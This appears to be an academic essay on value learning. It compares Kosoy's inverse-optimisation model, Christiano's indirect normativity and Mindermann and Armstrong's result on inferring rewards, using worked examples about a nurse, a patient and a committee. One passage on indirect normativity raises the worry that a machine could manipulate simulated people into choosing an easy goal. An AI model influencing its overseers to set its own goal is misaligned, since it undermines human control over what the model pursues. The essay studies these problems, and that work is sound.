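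They manage this by giving up the search for hidden values. On their view, a person's choices are a guide to her welfare, whatever may lie behind them. Suppose the nurse buys a ticket in the shop on Friday, but would put the $2 towards the house if she had to decide on Monday. P* then ranks neither option above the other. Analysts may exclude choices that a person made while confused or manipulated. One analyst could exclude Friday's choice as a lapse of self-control, while another could exclude Monday's on the ground that people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a conflict of this form and conclude that choices alone can't resolve it.

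A machine could act on such a ranking where it is clear and leave the rest to the nurse. Kosoy's formula searches only among complete utility functions, so it would need some change to produce such a ranking. It could, for example, keep every utility function that scores close to the best and rank one option above another only when all of those functions do. Bernheim and Rangel prove a similar result for a person who maximises a separate utility function under each ancillary condition. If any set of options can occur with any condition, then x P* y exactly when all those functions give x a higher number than y.

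### From physical facts to desires

In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) gives a fuller version of Kosoy's remark about the physical universe. He asks us to suppose that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his entire physical history, and what depends causally on what. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

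Lewis doesn't think that we can work out the beliefs and desires of a person, Karl, from the physical facts alone, so he adds principles that link those facts to the mind. Under his principle of charity, we credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place, assuming that he learns from experience as we do and shares our most basic values. Under his rationalisation principle, those beliefs and desires must make sense of what Karl does. If Karl's arm goes up, he should have a belief and a desire that together give him a reason to raise it.

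Under the rationalisation principle, we can attribute to the nurse either a taste for excitement or a mistake about the odds, and the principle of charity helps us choose between them. If we would have overestimated the odds after hearing and reading what she has, we should suppose that she overestimates them too.

We can therefore agree with Kosoy that values belong to the physical world and still doubt that every person has a utility function. The physical facts about Joe, together with the right principles, may determine that he prefers the large slice to the small one and has no settled preference between cake and fruit. Explaining the missing preference doesn't require anything outside the physical universe. Her last step is strong if read only as the claim that facts about people determine whatever values they have. It doesn't establish what form those values take, or that *behaviour*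 alone is enough to find them.

Kosoy's later definition has much the same structure as Lewis's, but replaces charity with a preference for short descriptions. Charity brings in a great deal of knowledge about people, but it would mislead us about the Zerg, whose basic values differ from ours. A preference for short descriptions applies to the Zerg as easily as to the nurse, but it provides far less information about either. Lewis (1983) admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had put the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is not the only being of his kind. If he was right, a theory that infers the nurse's values from facts about her alone may leave out evidence it needs.

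### Looking for something other than a utility function

Some researchers think a utility function would be the wrong thing to look for even if people were consistent. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that it records what people prefer but not why. For example, American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To work out how to treat aeroplanes, it wasn't enough to know that people had favoured unlimited ownership. One also had to know why they cared about owning land, and see that flights far overhead took little from them.

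Sotala suggests that human values are concepts. People form these concepts by abstracting from situations that have been rewarding, and come to value the concepts for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept encodes at least part of its value. The nurse, for example, may have a concept of a home of her own, formed from many happy evenings in other people's kitchens.

A theory of values in this sense would have to identify concepts and feelings inside a person, which requires the kind of psychology that Taylor expected to take so much work. It would also need a rule for cases where wanting and liking don't match, because the brain handles them by separate processes and people can crave what they don't enjoy. Sotala gives more weight to liking, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. Under that rule, the nurse's weekly ticket reflects one of her values if she enjoys it,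 but may be only a compulsion if she just craves it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some of these values may have no common scale. One alternative it lists is a utility with several components. Suppose we score the nurse's options for excitement and security. A ticket gets (3, 1) and saving the money gets (1, 3), so neither is better on both counts and the theory doesn't rank them. A ticket with a partial refund gets (3, 2), which beats the plain ticket. A theory of this kind would have to find the components and when she is willing to trade one off against another.

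Their larger proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A theory of what one person values would then no longer supply the system's goal. It would probably still be useful, since a good assistant has to know what the person it is helping wants. They cover many topics briefly and say they don't aim to give a decisive argument for any one claim.

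By contrast, de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accepts that a number can represent how much a person values an outcome, but wants a theory to record where the number comes from. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his behaviour that he would hate it. Anyone can work it out, though, from his wish to stay healthy. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

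V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the value that *o* has for its own sake. In the simplest version, which treats each *x* separately, the impact is the difference in value between having *x* and not having it, multiplied by how much the person thinks *o* changes the probability of *x*. Suppose the nurse values having a house 100 units more than not having one, and believes that regular saving raises her chance of getting one from 20% to 70%. Saving is then worth 100 × 0.5 = 50 units to her, even if she gets no pleasure from it.

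This would require a theory to return intrinsic values and beliefs separately, as Kosoy's formula already tries to do. The separation is useful when a belief is false. If the nurse values the ticket only because she overrates her chances, one can correct the probability and recompute the ticket's value without changing what she cares about for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should act on the corrected value. He asks whether it should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe that smoking is nearly harmless.

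He cites many neuroscientific studies in which a common currency of subjective value best explains people's motivation. This is some evidence that the brain computes something like a utility. It doesn't show that the utility of a cake stays the same when the cake is moved to the back of the counter. And if the intrinsic values are unsettled, everything his formula derives from them is uncertain too.

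Taylor later came closer to Kosoy's premise than most of these writers. She defined values as the goals of the approximate expected-utility maximisers in the human brain, and assumed there is at least one. She preferred this to relying on what people say they value, because people misreport their preferences, and she expected upbringing to affect the maximisers' goals less than what people say. Another participant doubted that values could be so deeply built in, given that the same species has produced both Jains, who try not to harm any living thing, and the armies of Genghis Khan. On Taylor's definition, a theory would have to locate the maximisers in the brain and infer their goals from how they plan; predicting a person's words or actions wouldn't be enough.

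If there are several maximisers, the theory must also combine them, and the nurse becomes a case of Christiano's committee. Kosoy argued in 2016 that if a committee's members cooperate so well that none can gain unless another loses, and they can choose between plans at random, their joint policy maximises some weighted average of their utility functions, which can serve as the committee's own. Christiano replied that real committees haven't reached such a bargain, and that he saw no way to recover one from their decisions except by working out how they would deliberate. The maximisers inside one person may not have reached one either. One of the nurse's might want excitement and another the house, and both might be better off with one special draw a month than with a ticket every Friday. In that case her actual purchases don't maximise any weighted average of the two utility functions.

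## Telling mistakes from values when reasoning is limited

People with clear goals still act against them when finding the best action would take longer than they have. A commenter on an AI safety forum gave the example of a quiz in which contestants must say whether some very distant digit of pi is even, and have a foot shot off if they get it wrong. A machine that assumes people always act optimally would conclude that the losers like having a foot shot off when asked about mathematics. But the same people would refuse a plain offer to shoot them in the foot, so it's far more likely that they wanted to keep the foot and couldn't do the calculation.

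Kosoy's 2016 model of irrationality extends this explanation to human error in general. She treats a person as choosing reasonably given their beliefs, which may be wrong about logical facts. These are facts that follow from what the person already knows but that they haven't had time to work out. In this model, a mistake is a reasonable choice based on a false belief. To recover the person's values, Kosoy looks for all the utility functions that would make the choices reasonable given those beliefs, and picks one.

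### The utility functions that fit a policy

She starts with a perfectly rational agent playing a game in which the agent and chance take turns until they arrive at an outcome. Each policy π gives every outcome some probability, and μ stands for the whole list of these probabilities. M is the set of all the lists that the agent could bring about by choosing one policy or another, or by choosing between policies at random. We see which μ the agent chose and want to know its utility function. The candidates are

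C(μ) = { u : no list in M has a higher expected u than μ }.

Suppose the nurse can end up with a house, a car or nothing. We call the value of the house *h* and the value of the car *c*, and set the value of nothing at zero. She gives up a guaranteed car for a 50% chance of a house, but keeps the car when the chance is only 30%. Her first choice implies that *c* ≤ 0.5*h*, and her second that *c* ≥ 0.3*h*. Values of 100 for the house and 40 for the car fit both choices, as do 200 and 80, or 100 and 35.

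On a graph with *h* on one axis and *c* on the other, the values that fit form a wedge with its tip at zero. Mathematicians call such a set a convex cone. Multiplying a function in the cone by a positive number gives another function in the cone, and so does adding two of its functions. Sums stay in the cone because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a policy that is best for each of two functions is also best for their sum.

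The tip of the cone is the function that gives the house, the car and nothing the same value. This function fits any behaviour, so Kosoy uses a rule that picks a point in the interior of the cone, such as its centre. For the nurse, this rule might make the car worth 40% of the house.

More choices make the cone narrower. If the nurse would also take a 45% chance of the house and refuse a 38% chance, the car must be worth between 38% and 45% as much as the house. Kosoy expects that in a complicated enough game the cone will usually be so narrow that any point inside it is close to the agent's real utility function. This requires the list of outcomes to stay the same as the number of choices grows. If we treated "a car kept after refusing a 38% chance" and "a car kept after refusing a 30% chance" as separate outcomes with separate values, each new choice would add unknowns, and the cone might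 never become narrow in the directions that matter.

### Worlds that a limited reasoner cannot exclude

The agent described so far knows everything that follows from what it knows, which no person does. Someone who has never tried dividing 91 by 7 may bet that 91 is prime, even though it isn't prime in any possible world. To represent such a bet, Kosoy adds what she calls "impossible possible worlds" to the list of outcomes. These are outcomes that logic rules out but the agent hasn't yet been able to exclude.

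The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* distinguishes logical impossibility from the everyday kind. A traveller stuck in Paris traffic half an hour before take-off can't reach the airport in time, but only because of the transport available. In a logically impossible world, the laws of logic may fail.

Kosoy's model has two sets of probabilities. The agent's own beliefs, *p*, give some probability to impossible worlds. The corrected probabilities, *p\**, are those of someone who knows every logical truth, so they give impossible worlds none. She also requires *p* to give some probability to every world that has some under *p\**, which prevents the agent from starting out too sure of a falsehood for any amount of thought to correct it.

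To find the agent's values, she computes the cone with *p*, since the agent chose using its own beliefs, and picks a utility function from the cone's interior. This function covers impossible worlds as well as possible ones, and she keeps only its values for the possible worlds.

### The two pills

Kosoy illustrates the model with a patient who has to choose between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. Each outcome consists of three facts: which kind of medicine works, which kind a double-blind trial favoured, and which pill the patient took. The patient wants the pill that works, so we can give that pill a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.

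In this example, the trial favours whichever medicine works by logical necessity, so a world where it favours the wrong medicine is impossible. Kosoy notes that in a more realistic model, the trial would be very likely, but not logically certain, to favour the medicine that works. In the example, the conventional medicine works, and the trial showed that it does.

The patient sees the result of the trial but starts out 90% sure that homeopathy is the better medicine. Sometimes the patient has no time to think about what the result implies and treats it as irrelevant. The homeopathic pill then has an expected value of 0.9 and the conventional pill 0.1, so the patient takes the homeopathic one. At other times the patient can work out that the trial favours whichever medicine works, and becomes certain that the conventional pill does. The expected values are then 0 for the homeopathic pill and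 1 for the conventional pill, so the patient takes the conventional one.

Before thinking, the patient can't rule out the opposite conclusion, that the trial favours whatever *doesn't* work. A patient who is 90% sure that homeopathy works and sees a trial favouring conventional medicine should expect to reach that conclusion with 90% probability. The patient never actually reaches it, but their policy covers the case, and the table includes it.

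| | No time to think | Realises that the trial is right | Concludes that the trial is backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient does | homeopathic | conventional | homeopathic |
| Best choice for someone who wants the pill that works | homeopathic | conventional | homeopathic |
| Best choice for someone who likes homeopathic pills | homeopathic | homeopathic | homeopathic |
| Best choice for someone who likes conventional pills | conventional | conventional | conventional |

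A desire for the pill that works explains all of the patient's purchases, but a liking for homeopathic pills doesn't explain why the patient buys conventional ones after having time to think. This would be true even if the patient had time to think before only one purchase in a hundred. Someone who inferred the patient's values by counting purchases would then find 99 homeopathic pills and one conventional pill, and wrongly conclude that the patient values homeopathic pills.

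The algebra shows why the rare choice carries so much weight. Let *d* be how much better the patient considers the conventional pill in the real world, where conventional medicine works and the trial says so. Let *e* be how much better the patient considers the homeopathic pill in the impossible world where homeopathy works although the trial favoured conventional medicine. The hurried choice is reasonable if

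0.9e ≥ 0.1d,

and the considered choice is reasonable if d ≥ 0. The hurried choice is mainly evidence about *e*, which Kosoy discards because it concerns an impossible world. The considered choice settles which pill the patient prefers in the world that exists. She expects the same in general: choices that a person makes after a lot of thought will dominate the result, because hurried choices are largely about worlds that can't exist. Nobody has to add a separate rule that considered choices deserve more trust.

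The nurse has never worked out the odds of her lottery, so she has bought every ticket without much thought. If doing the arithmetic would make her stop, the tickets are a mistake, and if she would keep buying them, she presumably enjoys them. Her past purchases don't show which she would do, so someone has to infer it from other evidence.

The model also doesn't account for accidental slips. In the cone, one considered choice counts as much as 99 hurried ones. If the patient thinks everything through and then picks up the wrong box, the inferred function will rank the wrong pill higher. A usable version would have to allow for random error, as most methods of inverse reinforcement learning do.

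### What the result owes to the patient's beliefs

The pill example depends on knowing what the patient believed at each moment. Suppose an investigator misreads the considered choice and thinks the patient had decided the trial was backwards. To the investigator, the patient then took the conventional pill while believing homeopathy works, and so seems to want the pill that fails.

Less dramatic errors matter as well. Let the patient's utility be 1 for a pill that works, plus a bonus *b* for a homeopathic pill whether it works or not. If *q* is the probability that the patient gives to homeopathy when there is no time to think, the hurried choice is reasonable when q + b ≥ 1 − q, and the considered choice when 1 ≥ b. Together they give

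1 − 2q ≤ b ≤ 1,

and the middle of this range is 1 − q. When q is 0.9, the bonus can lie anywhere from −0.8 to 1, and the middle is 0.1, a slight fondness for homeopathic pills. An investigator who wrongly supposed that the patient gave homeopathy only a 5% chance would get a range from 0.9 to 1, with its middle at 0.95.

A machine that used the bonus of 0.95 would give the patient the homeopathic pill even when it was 97% sure that the conventional one worked, because 0.03 + 0.95 is more than 0.97. With a bonus of 0.1, which would produce the same behaviour in the patient, the machine would choose the conventional pill as soon as it was more than 55% sure that pill worked.

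Kosoy herself objected that inferring beliefs and values together can lead to overfitting, where a model has so much freedom that it can match any data and so explains none of it. She hoped to represent a limited reasoner's beliefs with what she calls optimal predictors, which make estimates as good as those of any efficient algorithm. But this standard applies only in the long run, as computing time grows, so a suitable choice of starting beliefs can produce any behaviour in someone who has little time to think.

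That freedom lets the model cover many human mistakes. It can even cover Joe, who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, if we suppose that he believes the front dessert is better until he thinks about it. But the same freedom makes hurried choices nearly worthless as evidence of what people value. If we know only that the patient took the homeopathic pill in a hurry, and we can choose *q* as we like, then every bonus from −1 upwards fits. The patient could dislike homeopathic pills almost as much as pills that don't work, and have taken one because they were nearly certain it was the cure.

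Kosoy admitted she had no impeccable argument against this objection. She expected the right formalism to balance underfitting against overfitting, because it seems natural for an outside observer to attribute human values to humans without ever watching anyone deliberate for an extremely long time. People do this with one another, but they can ask what they would believe in the other person's place, as Lewis's principle of charity recommends, whereas a formula has to get that information from somewhere else.

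The commenter who described the quiz about pi ran into the same difficulty. They proposed that the machine consider every kind of bounded agent a person might be, and favour simple goals and fast, roughly correct ways of pursuing them. They conceded that much of the "magic" was in choosing what to favour. Another participant agreed that people should count as bounded agents of some kind, but said that removing the magic was the open problem.

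### A committee that settles for less

Christiano's committee example tests the model differently, since the committee's members may know all the relevant facts and still do badly. Suppose two members have three options. The first is worth 10 to one member and 0 to the other, written (10, 0). The second is worth (0, 10), and the third is a compromise worth (6, 6).

If the first member's utility has weight *w* and the second's has weight 1 − w, the options have weighted averages of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 6. The compromise is best when 10w ≤ 6 and 10(1 − w) ≤ 6, so any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first member would explain why a committee chose it. Kosoy's rule would pick a function near the middle of that range, which counts the members about equally. This is a case of her general result about efficient compromises, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

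Even here, a machine might do something that the committee would never have agreed to. Suppose it can offer a new option worth (30, 1). With equal weights this scores 15.5, so the machine takes it, and the second member goes from 6 to 1. If the members negotiated again under John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, they would instead choose at random between the new option and the second member's favourite, with expected values of about 17 and 5. Kosoy pointed out that a Nash bargain over a small set of options doesn't carry over to a larger one, and wasn't sure whether this was a serious flaw.

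Real committees often fail to reach an efficient compromise. Suppose the two members deadlock and end up with (5, 5). Whatever the weights, the deadlock's weighted average is 5 and the compromise's is 6, so no weighting makes deadlock the best choice. The only functions in the full cone that fit this behaviour rank deadlock at least as high as every other option. An investigator who assumes the committee's behaviour reflects its values would therefore conclude that it likes being deadlocked.

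Christiano agreed that rational agents, under suitable conditions, eventually settle on behaviour that is optimal for some utility function, but objected that Kosoy was assuming they had already done so. He thought individual people were in the same position as the committee, or a messier one. In his simplest models, a person consists of interacting processes with different goals, or has preferences that change over time or depend on the options available. Such a person may also have conflicting preferences about which preferences to have.

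Kosoy replied that she saw no difference in principle between an imperfectly rational committee and an imperfectly rational person, and that the pill model would handle both. This is plausible for some committees. If the members rejected the compromise because they misread the budget, and would accept it after checking the figures, the deadlock resembles the hurried purchase of a homeopathic pill.

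Other deadlocks are harder to explain in this way. Each member may understand the compromise but believe there is an 80% chance that the other will give in. Holding out then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 for each member, which is better than 6, so they both hold out and end up with 5 each. In Kosoy's model, the agent has a single set of beliefs, which can't give each member an 80% chance of winning. To see what went wrong, an investigator has to model the members separately, which requires knowing how the committee is structured. For a person with conflicting drives, it would require knowing how the mind is structured.

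### Predicting the end of deliberation

Christiano's own proposal, indirect normativity, avoids this because it doesn't require working out what the agent is optimising. *Indirect decision theory* describes a version for a single person, in which the utility of a world is how good that person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea precise. The designers start with an exact description of a human being, such as a brain simulation, and define a virtual environment in which that person has powerful computers and can think for an extremely long time. At the end, the person enters a utility function at a terminal, and the machine's goal is to maximise whatever function the person would have entered. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to AI control, but as far as he knew, it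 was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

The machine only has to reason about how the simulation would probably end, then choose the actions that do best on average given its uncertainty. Running the simulation would take far too much computation. In 2016 Christiano preferred to have the imagined person consider the consequences of each action the machine could take and score the action from 0 to 1. That way, nobody would need to decide beforehand what kind of thing a utility function is.

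The method needs no theory of how the agent is built. The investigator predicts what the two committee members would agree on if they could negotiate for as long as they liked, and their deadlock doesn't have to maximise anything. Similarly, the investigator predicts what the nurse would say about lotteries after studying the odds, buying a few more tickets and consulting anyone she wanted to.

When Christiano first presented the idea, readers of the forum LessWrong raised several difficulties. One reader pointed out that a village fool in the simulation would fail to use the opportunity, and asked how we could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Another worry was that the people in the simulation might influence the machine's goal while the machine influenced them. If they try to predict what the machine will do with their answer, a clever machine could have a reason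 to behave in ways that lead them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. The simulation can block all input from the machine, but the people inside might still decide that modelling the machine was useful.

Christiano later added his own concern that people in such an environment would be very unlike those in the real world and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He outlined another version in which people live in the real world, protected by their machines, and say what they want for their own futures. If it turns out that a machine can't give them what they want, it goes back to the start and considers a different course. He acknowledged that people who discover that something went wrong long ago may not want to report it, because the machine would then choose a different history in which they never exist.

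Both versions also leave the designers to decide what counts as good deliberation. The nurse might reach one view of lotteries after a year with a statistician and another after a year with a novelist. If her true values are whatever good deliberation leads to, we can't use them to judge which year was better deliberation.

### Whether inversion gives the same answer

Kosoy offered the pill example as evidence that inverse optimisation would recover the results of long deliberation by itself. The inferred function assigns a higher value to the pill that the patient would choose after thinking, and nobody has to design a virtual room for the patient to think in.

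*extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a forum post responding to Christiano's proposal, similarly objects that the proposal leaves simulated people to study how humans make decisions and to idealise that procedure by its own criteria. The post recommends assigning the first task to neuroscience and the second to the theory of how agents reason about their own decisions, then giving the resulting utility function to a machine.

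Christiano doubted that inversion could avoid working out the deliberation itself, and the pill example supports him more than Kosoy's description suggests. The sign of *d* determines which pill the machine provides, and it came entirely from what the patient does after thinking. We can't infer that from the hurried purchases.

Inversion could still be useful, because once we know that the patient wants whatever works, we can choose a treatment for a different illness without predicting another long deliberation. But we can only do this if the account of the patient's beliefs is right, and the range of bonuses from 0.1 to 0.95 shows how much can go wrong if it isn't.

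We can partly test predictions about deliberation. An investigator can predict what the nurse will think of lotteries after an hour with a calculator, give her the hour, and check. No similar test will show whether she values excitement at 0.1 or 0.95. This is Taylor's point about feedback again, and it favours Christiano's approach for short deliberations, but nobody can check a prediction about what she would think after a thousand years.

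### Values that depend on unsolved philosophy

Deliberation matters more in Wei Dai's question about the Zerg than in the example of the two pills. The values of these imaginary aliens depend on philosophical problems they haven't solved. No trial can settle such problems, and the Zerg may not even agree on what a solution would look like.

Kosoy answered with the example of the Zerg, who consider things called rubes sacred and things called bleggs abhorrent. They all agree that red cubes are rubes and blue egg-shaped objects are bleggs. But some think blue cubes are rubes, others think they are bleggs or neither, and many aren't sure. Kosoy supposes it is a logical fact that, with enough time to deliberate, the Zerg would conclude that blue cubes are rubes.

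In her view, the Zerg are uncertain about the sentence "blue cubes are rubes" in the same way that the hurried patient with the pills is uncertain about what the trial implies. If more thought would lead them to accept the sentence, then blue cubes already have positive value for them, whatever they say now. She regards philosophical problems as questions about concepts with no clear-cut meaning, and compares the implicit rules people follow in discussing them to Ludwig Wittgenstein's language games.

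People can be wrong about what their own values imply. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* compares a person's morality to a short computer program that prints so many 1s before it stops that their count has 1,440 digits. Someone can have the program without being able to list its output. The paper gives the example of Bob, who may be wrong about whether fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting that belief might change what he values as a means to something else, but it wouldn't change what he values for its own sake. Bob may also have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, and might not have defined it as he does if he had understood consciousness.

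Blue cubes resemble Bob's idea of a person more than they resemble his belief about fetuses, and the comparison with the pills is weaker for them. The patient's question has an answer that doesn't depend on how the patient thinks about it, whereas the question about blue cubes has an answer only because Kosoy stipulates that all the Zerg would reach the same conclusion. If Zerg who first compared blue cubes with red cubes decided that shape matters most and called them rubes, while those who first compared them with blue eggs decided that colour matters most and called them bleggs, there would be no single conclusion for a model of the Zerg to contain. Christiano had suggested that people's conflicting preferences might develop in this way, with the result depending on the path their reflection takes. His own method would face the same problem, but its designers would at least have to choose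 a starting point openly.

Dai then asked how Kosoy's utility function would differ from Christiano's, and whether hers would also contain a simulated human. He wondered if the main difference was that her method would infer the person's beliefs about logical facts as well. A machine could then use those beliefs to act sensibly before it had enough computing power to finish the philosophy.

Kosoy said the main advantage of her approach over Christiano's was that a machine with such a goal would be more feasible to build. Both approaches need a formal description of a human, which either neuroscientists or the machine would have to supply. Christiano's also needs a virtual environment and a language in which the simulated person can specify a utility function, while hers infers the function directly from the description. She also thought that a goal defined by an enormous simulation would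 give a learning machine too little structure to work with.

Kosoy conceded part of Christiano's case. She had first said that indirect normativity was viable but depended on a theory of agents that are part of the physical world. Christiano's replies persuaded her that people could perhaps do without that theory by using hypothetical deliberation to score the actions open to a machine, such as the programs it might run. She now thought it more likely that the problem could be solved this way, although the approach had its own difficulties. In a later edit to the same comment, she largely took this back and pointed to her reply to Dai, where she argued that before anyone can find the right utility function for a machine, they need to know what kind of object a utility function is, including what it assigns values to and how hard it may be to compute.

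## Whether the evidence singles out one utility function

If investigators don't know what a person believes, they can learn little about values from that person's hurried choices. In a 2015 post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers what an investigator could infer from all possible behavioural evidence. He imagines that the investigator has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes the practical obstacles, but he thought it was still wide open, and very hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

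The nurse's table would list what she would do if tickets cost $3, if a friend won the jackpot, or if someone explained the odds. With this table a machine could predict her perfectly. But we usually choose between models by how well they predict, and a perfect model of the nurse would reproduce her habit of buying a ticket every Friday. To do better for her than she does for herself, a machine has to discard some of her behaviour. The account of her mistakes determines which behaviour to discard, so Christiano considers that account the main part of the problem. He doubts that writing it would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

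He also warns that a principled answer may be the wrong one. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, because evolution shaped the brain for that. Some researchers explain biases as the best use of limited computation in the environment where people evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this explanation assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they certainly don't.

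### What remains open when the planner is known

A *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Even if the investigator already knows the nurse's planner, more than one reward function can fit her behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward function that gives everything the same value is consistent with any behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function would go undetected even with unlimited data.

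Some of these changes are harmless. Suppose a reward next month counts for 90% of the same reward today. Take any reward function for the nurse and add 9 points in the month when she completes the deposit for her house. Then subtract 1 point for each later month in which she keeps the deposit, and 10 points in the month when she spends it. If she spends it one month after completing it, the loss of 10 counts for 9 and cancels the gain. If she keeps it forever, the monthly losses also add up to 9. No plan gains or loses anything overall, so her behaviour can't reveal whether the extra points are there. In general the change is

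R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the action *a* takes her from situation *s* to situation *s′*, γ is the 90%, and Φ can be any number attached to a situation. In this example Φ is 10 when she has a deposit and 0 when she doesn't. A machine can maximise either reward function, because the same plans are best under both.

Other changes are harmless only while the nurse's surroundings stay the same. Suppose she knows her chance of winning the lottery is 1 in 10 million, and consider three reward functions for a ticket, ignoring what she would do with the money.

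| Reward for losing | Reward for winning | Average at 1 in 10 million | Average at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | −9,999,998 | 1 | −9,998 |

If she only ever plays the first lottery, she behaves the same way under all three. But whether a machine helps her by finding a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning depends on whether she likes the excitement, wants to win or dreads winning. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that many kinds of evidence can't show how reward is divided among an action's possible results. If those results have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward function learned from such evidence could assign the action almost any value.

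The investigator could distinguish the three reward functions by also watching the nurse's choices in lotteries with other odds. Christiano's table already includes those choices, so it can remove this kind of ambiguity if the investigator knows the nurse's planner.

Mistakes can also show how much more a person values one option than another, if their pattern is known. One common model assumes that people choose the worse of two options more often when the options are closer in value. In one version of it, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. The choices of someone who never errs show only which option they value more. But Skalse and colleagues note that inferring values from mistakes in this way depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that people rarely fit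 such models perfectly.

### When the planner is unknown too

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a pair (p, R), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner that produces the behaviour p(R). They drop the assumption that the investigator knows the planner, so an investigator who knows the person's complete policy π must find a pair with p(R) = π.

Without further assumptions, any reward function *R* is compatible with a person's policy π, because one can define a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. A machine that acts without knowing the reward function can also fall far short of the best outcome. Suppose it has two buttons, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person it serves. If it presses a button worth −1 when the other is worth 1, it falls short by 2. Tossing a coin limits its expected shortfall to 1, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. Mindermann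 and Armstrong cite a general version of this result, in which every policy a machine could follow risks an expected shortfall of at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, which here means choosing the pair with the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem, because certain absurd pairs also have very short descriptions. They give three such pairs that fit any policy.

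| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

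These pairs are short because each can be built from the shortest pair that fits the nurse. Suppose that shortest pair takes N bits to describe. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three absurd pairs. If those instructions take 30 bits, none of the three needs more than N + 30 bits, however complicated the nurse is.

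A similar argument applies to any reasonable account of her. If (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which she has the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever values it is given. Adding two minus signs hardly changes the length of the description. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether the nurse wants a house and pursues it fairly well, or dreads having one and is bad at avoiding it.

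Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that penalizing running time as well as length doesn't help either. The planner that ignores its input takes about as long to run as the nurse's own policy. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complicated would still allow an absurd pair, which could treat the nurse as wanting nothing on weekdays and as never making a mistake at weekends.

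### What the theorem leaves unproved

These results depend on the programming language used to measure description length. In a language that encodes the right pair as a single 0 and gives every other pair a very long code, the right pair would be the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring the operations that build the absurd pairs to have short programs, as they do in ordinary programming languages.

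Mindermann and Armstrong also don't prove that a reasonable pair is longer than the absurd ones. They only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the reasonable pair isn't close to the shortest. If it were the shortest of all, and each absurd pair really needed the extra 30 bits, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for every additional bit would make the reasonable pair about a billion times as probable as each absurd one.

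One argument is that dividing someone's behaviour reasonably into values and mistakes requires measuring every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and in a 1974 study people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices between gambles. Some of them changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. The authors conclude that a division of behaviour into values and mistakes contains information about the judge that isn't in the behaviour. They add that for thousands of years people have looked without success for a simple rule for making this division.

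These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but the conjecture isn't independent evidence against a theory of values. If a short program could turn any person's policy into a reasonable planner and reward function, that pair would need only slightly more bits than the policy, and the conjecture would be false. Accepting the conjecture therefore means assuming that no such program exists. But even if one did exist, simplicity alone wouldn't select the reasonable pair, because the absurd pairs would be about as short, so the program would have to select it on some other ground.

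### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy proposes such a ground in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She attributes to Armstrong and Mindermann the claim that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function, and argues the opposite. Her measure scores an interpretation by how hard it is to pursue the goal as well as the agent does, minus the length of the goal's description. None of the three absurd pairs scores well. If the nurse wants nothing, every policy does as well as hers. If she hates everything she does, every policy does at least as well. If she wants to do exactly what she does, her success is hard to match, but the goal's description is long enough to offset that.

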